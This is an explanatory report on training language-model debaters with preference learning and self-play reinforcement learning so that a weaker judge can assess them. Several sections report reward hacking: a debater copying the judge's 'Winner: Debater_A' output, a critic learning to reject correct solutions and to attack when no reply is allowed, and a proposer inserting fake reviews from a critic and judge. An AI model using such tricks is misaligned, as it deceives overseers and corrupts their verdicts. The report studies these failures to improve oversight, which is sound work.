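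For the final experiment, the team used a version of Llama 3 with a context window long enough for a whole story. They fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches, along with 1,716 instruction-following examples to preserve that ability. Of the speeches, 564 came from the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, and the other 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debater with best-of-32. More than three quarters of the speeches had therefore been chosen by best-of-n selection, so Llama was trained to imitate optimized arguments before its preference training began.

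### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues wanted to use the judge's probabilities as rewards, but GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities were too extreme, so they fine-tuned the model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, each labelled with a human judge's verdict and confidence. About 10% of these verdicts may have been wrong. In preliminary work, training on the correct answers instead had produced a less well-calibrated judge, probably because those labels included no measure of uncertainty.

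The team taught the judge to write its confidence as a percentage, but the probability it assigned to the winning debater's name was better calibrated than that percentage.

In the preliminary update, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of an early version of this judge from 69% to 74% and lowered its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.17. The Brier score is the average squared error of the judge's probabilities, so lower is better. A judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

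Fine-tuning also stopped two tricks from working on the judge. With the original judge, a debater defending the wrong answer could raise the error rate by 10 percentage points by opening and closing its speech with the question and its own answer. Ending the speech with "Winner: Debater_A", in imitation of the judge's output, worked equally well. It was worth looking for such tricks before preference training, which could easily have reinforced any that a debater stumbled on.

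### Sampling two speeches at every turn

Both sides of a training debate are the same model. To get comparable speeches, Arnesen and colleagues used a procedure they call branching rollouts.

1. The software chooses one side as the target. The target writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one. This gives two versions of the opening round.
2. In each version, both sides read the openings and reply. The target again writes two alternatives, which makes four complete debates.
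3. The judge reads each debate and gives the probability that the target's answer is correct.
4. Each reply gets the score of the one debate it appears in. Each opening gets the average score of its two debates.

This produces one pair of opening speeches and two pairs of replies. Both speeches in a pair respond to the same prompt and defend the same answer, so neither has an easier case to make. The software then repeats the procedure with the other side as the target. The 1,252 questions yielded 7,512 pairs and required about 10,000 verdicts.

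This method scores an opening partly by how well it holds up against a real reply, whereas Khan and colleagues' selection step put a stock sentence in place of the opponent. But the scores are noisy, because each depends on only two continuations and a good reply can make up for a poor opening.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their starting point was the usual aim of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to earn a high reward r without moving too far from a reference model. The ideal model for this trade-off, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, writes response y to prompt x with probability

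π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y, x)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model, β sets the penalty for moving away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y, x) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two responses. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that one response beats another as σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale.

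Putting these together gives the standard DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

In a debate, x is everything the debater reads before speaking, including the story and the debater's assigned answer. The better speech is y_w and the worse one is y_l. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, writes speech y after reading x, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model that training started from. The two models are identical at first, so the bracket is zero and σ is 0.5. Training lowers the loss by making the better speech more likely relative to the worse one.

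### Keeping the judge's margin

Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech beat the other. Since the judge gives probabilities, Arnesen and colleagues changed the loss to take account of the margin. If the judge's scores for two speeches y₀ and y₁ are C₀ and C₁, the target preference is

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁)),

with γ = 7 for debate. The model's current preference, P_θ, is the σ expression in the standard loss, with y₀ in place of y_w and y₁ in place of y_l. The new loss is

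L = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) − α log π_θ(y_w|x).

The last term, with α = 0.005, adds a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on the better speech. This helps because DPO compares speeches only with each other, so it can make both less likely as long as the worse one falls further. The paper prints the term as +απ_θ(y_w) instead, which would penalize the better speech. This is presumably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the opposite aim.

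Suppose the judge gives 0.80 and 0.70 to the two debates that follow one opening, and 0.60 and 0.50 to the two that follow the other. The openings' average scores are 0.75 and 0.55, so the target is P = σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

Suppose that partway through training, the log ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) is +0.6 for the better opening and −0.4 for the worse one. Arnesen and colleagues set β to 0.5, so P_θ = σ(0.5 × 1.0), or about 0.62. The standard loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. The new loss, without the α term, is 0.57.

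The size of the next update depends on the distance between the target and P_θ. That distance is 0.38 for standard DPO, which has a target of 1, and 0.18 for the new loss. The new loss stops favouring the better opening once P_θ reaches 0.80. By then, the ratio between the two openings' probabilities has grown by a factor of e^2.8, or about 16. This is a small change per token, about 1.4% for speeches of 200 tokens. Standard DPO never quite reaches its target, so it keeps favouring the better opening.

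The difference is largest for near-ties. Two speeches that score 0.71 and 0.70 have a target of 0.52, so the new loss hardly distinguishes them. Standard DPO treats the higher-scoring speech as a clear winner, even though the judge might reverse the ranking on another reading.

### Judge accuracy after training

Arnesen and colleagues tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on 433 HARD questions. Each debate had two turns, with both sides speaking at once. The model trained only by imitation won 31% of its debates against the average checkpoint, while the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the imitation-only model.

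When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained model (p < 10⁻⁶). The paper doesn't name the significance test. Four points is about 17 of the 433 questions. Even if all 17 changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a sign test with one verdict per question would give a p-value of about 0.000015, which is larger than the one reported. The team must have used more data, perhaps several debates per question or all the checkpoints together. If they treated repeated debates on a question as independent, the p-value overstates the evidence that the result would hold on new questions. The upward trend appeared separately on easier and harder questions, which is somewhat reassuring.

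The 4-point rise in judge accuracy is also small next to the gain in persuasiveness, which was about 260 Elo points. Judge accuracy averaged 77% over all checkpoints. If it rose from 75% to 79%, the model's rating for defending correct answers would have started about 190 points above its rating for defending incorrect ones and ended about 230 points above it. On these assumptions, training added roughly 280 points to its defence of correct answers and 240 to its defence of incorrect ones, so most of what the model learned helped both sides.

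### Stronger consultancy baselines

Unlike a judge in ordinary consultancy, a debate judge sees arguments for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines to separate this advantage from the effect of having an opponent. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

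The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. The last two columns split the questions by whether the debater, before preference training, chose the correct answer when asked which one it would defend. It did so on 66% of the questions.

| Format | All questions | Debater chose correctly | Debater chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
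| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy shrinks to 2 points when the judge can read a case for each answer side by side. Those 2 points come almost entirely from the harder questions.

The stronger baselines still did not improve with training. Accuracy showed no clear trend in any of the three consultancy formats, even though the judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before preference training and 50% or 52% after it (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy didn't fall either, whereas it had fallen when Khan and colleagues applied best-of-n to consultants. Arnesen suspected the fine-tuned judge explained the difference. The original GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before they were trained.

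The preliminary results had been less favourable to debate. In the update, 16 debaters (four models, each with four values of n) gave one speech per debate. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but so did stronger consultants in double consultancy, and the two formats were about equally accurate (p = 0.38). Arnesen expected debate's advantage to appear in longer debates, where the sides could answer each other.

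In the later experiment, judges were no more accurate after two turns than after one. But the team also trained separate models for one-turn debates, in which debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and only the training differs. Judge accuracy started level for the two. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. This is probably the best evidence that training against an opponent matters. The preliminary comparison could easily have missed this effect, because only one of its four models had gone through preference training.

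### More quotations, little refutation

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before preference training. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations, although the number varied so much that the drop was barely significant. Consultants also grew repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in the final model's second speech came from its first.

More quotation should help a judge that can't see the story, but only if the quotations are relevant. In the preliminary work, Arnesen gave GPT-4 only the quotations from a speech and asked which answer they supported. GPT-4 was right between 59% and 72% of the time, and preference training the debater made little difference.

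Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the speeches. Its win rates for the debate checkpoints correlated with the original judge's at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. So the debaters had probably not learned tricks that worked only on the judge they trained against, while the consultants may have.

Refutation seems to have contributed very little, although it was central to the original case for debate. In one debate between copies of the trained model, about why a family was travelling, each side began its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The accuracy of one-turn debates suggests that the judge gained nothing from these apparent refutations.

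### Choices in setting up the training

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes DPO and similar methods as algorithms for static preference data. In self-play, such data goes out of date as the model improves, because the pairs compare speeches it would no longer write and show what worked against an opponent it no longer faces.

Arnesen and colleagues compromised by collecting data twice. After the first round of training, they used the improved model to generate another 7,512 pairs, added these to the old ones, and trained again from the imitation-only model. Collecting data more often would bring the method closer to reinforcement learning, and a model judge makes this easy because it can score new debates at any time. Arnesen and colleagues chose DPO mainly because it is easier to implement and tune. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimization shows up under DPO, which is a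 concern when the preferences come from a judge with exploitable errors.

In a test with one round of training per version, debaters trained on soft targets beat one trained with standard DPO. The version trained on the logarithm of the judge's probability won 67% of debates against it, and the version trained on the log odds won 71%. A third version, trained on the plain probability, won 59% of debates against the first and 58% against the second. Using the plain probability may have helped because a small error by the judge near 100% has a large effect on the log odds. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is about six times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%, while the two are about equal in plain probability.

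It is less clear how much supervised data a debater needs. About a hundred transcripts fixed the worst habits in the preliminary work, and adding the GPT-4-Turbo speeches raised win rates further. A newer model that already follows debate instructions well might need fewer examples, or none. The consultants' initial 36% win rate shows one risk of starting preference training from a model that imitates its training speeches poorly. The judge was trained on human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants, and it may have rated Llama's speeches lower partly because they were unlike any in its training data.

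Best-of-n can also supply the training pairs. Sixteen drafts already scored for one turn yield 120 possible pairs without further judging. Pairing the best draft with the worst gives the widest margin, but part of that margin is luck, because when scores are noisy, the highest tends to be an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate. Scoring those two drafts again would give a fairer training target. The drafts should also be scored against plausible opposing speeches. For best-of-n in the preliminary work, the team had the model write two simulated opposing speeches and scored every draft against both.

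The resulting debater depends on what the preferences measure. *InspireDebate* (2025) also applied DPO to debaters, but to improve their debating rather than the accuracy of verdicts. Its scoring system combined factual accuracy and logical validity with qualities like emotional appeal and clarity.

### How far the result goes

The experiment covers one reading task with a text hidden from the judge, and the debaters improved largely by quoting more of that text. Learning to quote more may not help debaters inform a judge that can already see all the information.

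The judge was also a much stronger model than the debaters, so the result is weak evidence about how a judge would handle debaters that reason better than it does. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge and prolong debates. Two rounds of DPO on about 15,000 pairs optimized the debaters against the judge far less than a long reinforcement-learning run would.

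A more basic limitation is that the debaters were assigned their answers. Half of the training pairs compared two defences of a wrong answer, and the loss rewarded the more convincing one. This trained the model to argue better for whichever side it was given, but not to choose the right one. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that this line of work had made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the goal is to train models that are more accurate themselves. That requires letting the model propose its own answers and rewarding it when the judge accepts them. But he noted that when both answers in a debate are wrong, it isn't obvious which verdict would push the model towards the truth.

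## Reinforcement learning by self-play

Reinforcement learning collects new debates for every update, whereas Arnesen and colleagues collected debates only twice. The model therefore learns from arguments it would currently write, against an equally skilled opponent.

### One training step

In a proposer–critic debate about a mathematics problem, a training step goes as follows.

1. The model, prompted as the proposer, writes several solutions to the same problem. Prompted as the critic, it writes a critique of each one.
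2. The judge scores every debate. The proposer receives r and the critic 1 − r.
3. The software subtracts the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward, and does the same separately for the critics. The result is called the advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

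Suppose there are four debates and the judge votes eight times on each.

| Debate | Votes for proposer | Proposer's reward | Proposer's advantage | Critic's reward | Critic's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.00 | +0.375 | 0.00 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.50 | +0.125 |

The proposers average 0.625 and the critics 0.375. The fourth solution won half of the votes, but training makes it less likely because the model's other attempts did better on average. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if the third solution is wrong and the judge missed the error, training still reinforces it.

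Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. Their policy-gradient expression also works for debate. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

g = E[ Σ_p Σ_{t∈T_p} A_p(τ) ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | s_t, p) ].

- θ stands for the model's weights, and g is the direction in which to change them.
- τ is one complete debate, and E is the average over sampled debates.
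- p is a role, here proposer or critic, and T_p is the set of turns in which that role speaks.
- s_t is everything the model has read before turn t, and y_t is what it then writes.
- π_θ(y_t | s_t, p) is the probability that the model writes y_t in that role. The gradient ∇_θ of its logarithm is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest.
- A_p(τ) is the advantage of role p in that debate.

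In the example, the proposer's part of g is a quarter of the sum of four gradients, multiplied by +0.125, −0.375, +0.375 and −0.125.

The two rewards in a debate always add up to 1, so no update can raise their total. The update still isn't zero, because the formula weights each role's outputs only by that role's own advantage. In effect, the update improves the proposer against the current critic and the critic against the current proposer.

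A practical complication is that the software that generates the debates may assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Thinking Machines' *Importance Sampling*, part of the documentation for a training service, gives the usual correction, which is to maximize

L(θ) = E_{x∼q}[ (p_θ(x) / q(x)) A(x) ].

Here x is an output, q(x) is its probability under the model that generated it, p_θ(x) is its probability under the model in training, and A(x) is its advantage. The software applies the ratio p_θ/q token by token. If a token is 10% more probable under the model in training than under the generating model, the advantage counts 10% more for that token.

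### Comparing like with like

Averaging all eight rewards in the example would give 0.5, and the proposers would look better than the critics only because this judge tends to accept solutions. The distortion grows as the game becomes more one-sided. If proposers average 0.9 and critics 0.1, a critique that earns 0.3 is unusually good. But its advantage over the joint average of 0.5 is −0.2, so the update makes it less likely.

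Over a very large number of debates these errors would cancel out, since subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. But each training step uses a limited number of debates, and the extra noise can be harmful. Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from the rewards. The model's written reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and its score on reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. When they trained the model without subtracting any average, its reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing and its score fell from 44% to 40%. This comparison shows that some baseline matters, but it is weaker evidence on whether each role needs its own.

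Grouping by role still leaves another unfair comparison. In the example, each critique attacked a different solution, and the second critic may have earned 0.75 only because the second solution was obviously wrong. Kenton and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 experiments by choosing one turn at random for each problem. The model wrote everything before that turn once, then wrote several versions of the turn, and the debate continued from each version to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributed to the update. When it was the critic's turn, all the critiques in the group therefore addressed the same solution, much like the paired speeches in Arnesen and colleagues' branching rollouts. However, only about half of a batch trains the proposer in a two-turn debate, and only about a third trains its opening solution if there is also a rebuttal.

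### One model in both roles

Both experiments used a single set of weights for the two sides, and the prompt specified the model's role. This saves memory, and Liu and colleagues point out that it also supplies an opponent that gets stronger as the model does. Learning to find errors as a critic might also help the model avoid them as a proposer, although neither experiment tested this.

When the two roles share weights, an update for one also changes the other. Kenton and colleagues list this interference as a drawback of their method. To keep training stable, they had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its single-player value. Separate weights would remove the interference but double the memory needed for the models.

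### Why a steady win rate says little

Self-play doesn't fix a proposer's win rate at 50%, as it does when debaters swap assigned answers. But a steady win rate can still mean either that neither role is learning or that both are improving at the same rate. To tell these apart, an experimenter can have earlier and later versions play each other. These are invented win rates for the proposer:

| | Earlier critic | Later critic |
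|---|---|---|
| Earlier proposer | 60% | 50% |
| Later proposer | 70% | 60% |

Each version has a 60% win rate against itself, but the later version does better than the earlier one as both proposer and critic, whichever version it plays against.

Liu and colleagues had their model play the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384, although they report that its reasoning kept improving. Another model, trained against a fixed Gemini opponent, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but ended up with lower reasoning scores than the self-play model. Liu and colleagues think it had mainly learned to exploit the habits of one opponent.

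Kenton and colleagues ran this kind of test on debaters, matching each proposer and critic with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The critic improved clearly during roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer during the first 40%. After that, there was no consistent trend. They also saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each role keeps relearning a counter to the other's latest tactic without lasting progress. But the test used only nearby versions, so it could have missed a slow cycle.

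### Anthropic's experiments in 2023

Anthropic's 2023 experiments used a simpler kind of debate, in which each debater wrote one long argument about a QuALITY story and never saw its opponent's. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with each other and lost coherence over several rounds. The researchers hoped that a good opening statement would at least anticipate the most obvious objections.

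The debaters and the judge all started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. The dataset had 1,586 training questions and 500 held-out questions, each with two possible answers. The debates used verified quotations, as Khan and colleagues' debates later did.

Best-of-n came before any training, as a low-compute check that the judge's preferences gave the debaters something to optimize. Khan and colleagues later used essentially the same selection procedure, including the stock sentence in place of the opponent's argument. Comparing every draft with every opposing draft would have been closer to self-play, but the stock sentence worked well enough and required much less compute. Because the same judge selected the arguments and decided the debates, a higher win rate was more or less expected.

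Training then used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A debater's reward was the judge's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) for its own answer minus the logit for the other answer. This difference equals the log odds of the debater's answer, so if the judge gives one answer 90%, its debater receives about +2.2 and the opponent about −2.2. The first version also added a score from a general preference model, but this proved unnecessary.

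This judge also learned during the run, unlike the frozen judges in later experiments. It trained on the correct answers, using the arguments the debaters were producing at the time. In initial runs with a fixed judge, debaters had learned a formula for defending wrong answers, in which they conceded that the other answer looked right "at first glance" and then rejected it. Training the judge alongside the debaters eliminated this problem.

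Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and the gains added up when the two were combined. The strongest debater had 50 steps of training and chose the best of 16 drafts. The judge improved as well:

| Training steps | Judge that reads the debate | Judge that sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

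The second judge trained on the same questions without the arguments and didn't improve on held-out questions. So the first judge had presumably learned something about assessing arguments, rather than general tricks for guessing answers.

However, each figure in the table averages over debaters of every strength, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects the judge's training. For a judge held at any one stage, stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy, so neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning showed the benefit that debate is supposed to bring. Accuracy fell sharply when the debater with the wrong answer was the stronger one, although the trained judge handled this better.

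The write-up attributes the weak effect mainly to the limited ability of the models of the time, and says the small range of tasks and data was the biggest obstacle to larger gains. Limited model ability is a plausible explanation, but it may apply more to the judge than to the debaters, since Arnesen and colleagues later saw accuracy rise with a small debater and a much stronger judge.

The debate format may also be to blame. In one debate by the strongest debater, the question was where the character Dan took Blote, who wanted a time machine. The correct answer was a prison, because that is where people "do time". The debater defending the wrong answer, a time machine factory, could quote Dan's false claims word for word, and the software verified the quotations. The debater defending the prison quoted the passage that reveals the pun, but the quotation failed the strict matching test,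 so the judge had instructions to distrust it. With a second turn, the honest debater could have corrected the quotation and explained that Dan was lying.

### A critic that learned to object to everything

In 2026, a group of researchers tried reinforcement learning on debates in which the model proposes its own answers. They first considered having both debaters propose solutions, but these were often practically the same, so the debaters agreed or argued about irrelevant details. Assigning a critic to attack the solution instead guarantees a disagreement.

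The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, and the problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. One set of runs used the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and another used the Qwen model itself. Each step covered 64 problems with eight debates per problem, and the researchers computed advantages separately for proposers and critics.

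They compared four training set-ups:

- In the short debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge decided.
- The long debate added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic.
- In consultancy, the judge saw only the proposer's solution. The proposer chose its own answer, so this was closer to ordinary RLAIF than to consultancy with assigned answers.
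- In RLVR, an automatic comparison with the correct answer replaced the judge.

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats ended up between consultancy and RLVR in accuracy, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four set-ups were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

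Meanwhile, in the long debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell in long debates, but more slowly and less severely.

Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by declaring a solution incomplete and short of a proof. In the long debates, it also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then condemn it in its final response, when the proposer could no longer answer.

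The proposer kept improving while its correct solutions were losing because a solution's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group average. Suppose that half of the solutions to a problem are correct, and that the critic is so effective that correct solutions receive an average reward of only 0.20 and incorrect ones 0.05. The group average is 0.125, so correct solutions still have a positive advantage on average and become more likely. The proposer can therefore learn as long as the judge ranks solutions in roughly the right order, even if the judge rejects nearly all of them. But if the critic gets every solution rejected outright, all rewards and advantages are zero, and the proposer learns nothing.

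The researchers suggest that this might be acceptable if developers only want the proposer's solutions and never show anyone the critiques. That seems risky, because on tasks without an answer key, a developer would have trouble noticing when the ranking becomes unreliable. The same weights also play both roles, so the model that gives the answers has had extensive practice at misleading a judge.

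### Incentives, the last word and the task

The researchers attribute the failure to two features of the game's rules. The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if the solution is correct, and nothing rewards it for being honest. It also speaks last in both formats, so no one can answer its final attack. The researchers expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks because the rules would be the same. They didn't test this explanation by changing the rules, so their evidence for it is the transcripts and the same pattern appearing with two judges.

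Kenton and colleagues focus instead on how easy the task was, noting that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognize correct solutions before training. They think this is why the researchers limited each output to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened the model and left it room to improve. An easy task could plausibly also encourage unfounded attacks, because when most solutions are correct, a critic that gets no reward for agreeing has few real errors to point out.

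Their own experiments suggest that the incentive and the last word don't make the failure inevitable. Their two-turn debates had both features, yet once they limited the length of critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. Before that, their critic also came to win almost every debate. The researchers' diagnosis therefore seems right about what the critic will try to do, but whether the critic succeeds depends on the judge, the task and the restrictions on what it can write.

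The rise in proposer accuracy over consultancy needs at least as much caution. The published curves come from a single random seed, although the researchers say that other runs looked similar. They also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and admit that they were to some extent hoping for a positive result. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, and the researchers did no runs without it to see whether it mattered.

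The experiment also lacked a control with a critic that was never trained, so it can't show that the proposer benefited from an opponent that improved alongside it. The researchers mention forthcoming work in which an untrained critic may do better than a trained one, which would conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with frozen critics. The researchers published the experiment as a progress update, and Kenton and colleagues still cited only that update in August 2026, so a fuller paper with these controls may not exist yet.

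The researchers propose two changes to the game. The first is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded. This would give the critic a reason to be careful, but if the same weak judge decides which critiques are unfounded, the proposer gains an incentive to dismiss valid ones too. The second is to have both sides write their final statements simultaneously. The critic could then no longer save its attack for a moment when the proposer can't respond, but it would still benefit from attacking correct solutions. The researchers are unsure whether such changes would make the game robust or only expose another weakness.

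Changing who objects and when may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a different game called prover–estimator debate. A prover breaks a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim it thinks the estimator has misjudged and breaks it down further, until a stronger model can check what is left. In theory, a prover can't gain from hiding an error among many small claims, because a well-calibrated estimator would give it nothing to exploit.

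The estimator and the prover had separate weights. The estimator trained on the stronger model's verdicts at every iteration, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning at every fifth. Guan and Hou report that the models still settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or made the debate uninformative. They conclude that training won't necessarily find an equilibrium even if debaters have an incentive to be honest there, and argue that the problem isn't only one of scale.

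Their experiment gives only limited support for the last point. Both roles used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model for stories of several thousand words, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training. A larger model might fail in the same way, but one that reliably follows the rules would be a fairer test of the game.

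## Keeping reinforcement learning from exploiting the judge

The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind are the best evidence so far that a critic can make reinforcement learning against a weak judge more reliable.

### Four ways to train the same model

The model in training was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The problems, split evenly between training and validation, resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge was a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose eight votes set the rewards.

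Both players reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only the visible text. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them, because a proposer might cite a theorem that doesn't exist.

Kenton and colleagues compared RLVR, ordinary RLAIF (which has no critic), debate with one critique, and debate with one critique followed by a rebuttal from the proposer. The rebuttal received the same reward as the solution. Except in RLVR, the team used the correct answers only for evaluation.

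### Results with and without a critic

The table gives the highest accuracy that each set-up reached on the validation problems with the standard judge.

| Set-up | Runs | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| One critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and RLVR.

The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth, as measured by the MCC. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained close to its peak.

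The 2-point gain at the peak is small and somewhat uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together. RLVR's 45% is also only a rough estimate because it comes from a single run.

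Slower training might explain part of the stability. The proposer trained at a quarter of the learning rate, with batches split between two roles, so it may have had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't test this. But slower training alone would not obviously raise the peak, and it didn't prevent failure in the early debate runs where the critic had no length limit. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would still be a useful control.

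### What the judge accepted and rejected

One published example comes from late in training without a critic. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in numerical order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. That leaves only the choice of which of letters 1 to 7 remain, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have finished letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 positions or already be finished, which makes k + 2 possibilities. The correct answer is therefore

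Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704, summing over k from 0 to 7.

The proposer added invented reviews to its solution, in which a critic found no flaws and the judge praised the logic. The real judge accepted the solution in the vote that Kenton and colleagues published. The real judge's explanation put letter 9 last, although the proposer had put it first. Both orders are possible, so noticing this discrepancy would have exposed the mistake.

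This impersonation of the critic or judge occurred in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%.

In an example with a critic, the proposer had to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. It answered about 15.86, using a value for the first sum that no positive real numbers can produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. The judge tried at length to find this minimum and failed, but it could confirm the critic's objection and reject the answer, which is how debate is supposed to help a judge that can't solve the problem itself.

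In a third example, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case, but the solution included a check of that case, and the judge rejected the claim. These examples show that the process can work as intended, but they don't show how often it does.

### Why the peak has to last

A developer with an answer key can stop training when accuracy is highest. Debate's advantage is then only the 2 points in the table. But a developer with an answer key could also use RLVR, so the case without a key is more important.

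Suppose accuracy at four successive checkpoints is 66%, 72%, 69% and 61%, while the average reward is 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.96. A developer who sees only the rewards will choose the last checkpoint, which is less accurate than the first. If accuracy instead stayed at its peak, the choice would hardly matter. The 72.6% accuracy for training without a critic is optimistic because Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to find each run's peak.

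The usual check for overfitting, which is to see whether the reward is much higher on training problems than on held-out ones, doesn't solve this problem. In these experiments, that gap was much smaller with the judge than with RLVR, even though the proposer without a critic was learning to fool the judge.

The team also repeated both RLVR and the training without a critic on a fifth of the training data. This lowered RLVR's reward on held-out problems much more than it lowered the reward from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick for convincing the judge may work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few exploitable problems in a large training set and then use it everywhere.

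### Limiting the critic

In the preliminary runs without word limits, the critic came to win almost every debate, and its critiques grew much longer. Kenton and colleagues add in their post on the study that accuracy collapsed.

The critic benefited from the judge's bias towards long arguments. It could also tailor its attack to a solution it had already read, while the proposer had to write one that would withstand any attack. The unfounded critiques in the other mathematics experiments of 2026 suggest that the critic's advantage wasn't limited to one judge.

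Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the software subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of words over it. The limit didn't apply to private reasoning, so the critic could still search for errors at length before reporting one.

Accuracy was similar with all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debates. A limit of around 100 words therefore seems a sensible starting point for problems like these. However, some subtle errors take more than 100 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain an error within the limit may raise a cruder objection instead.

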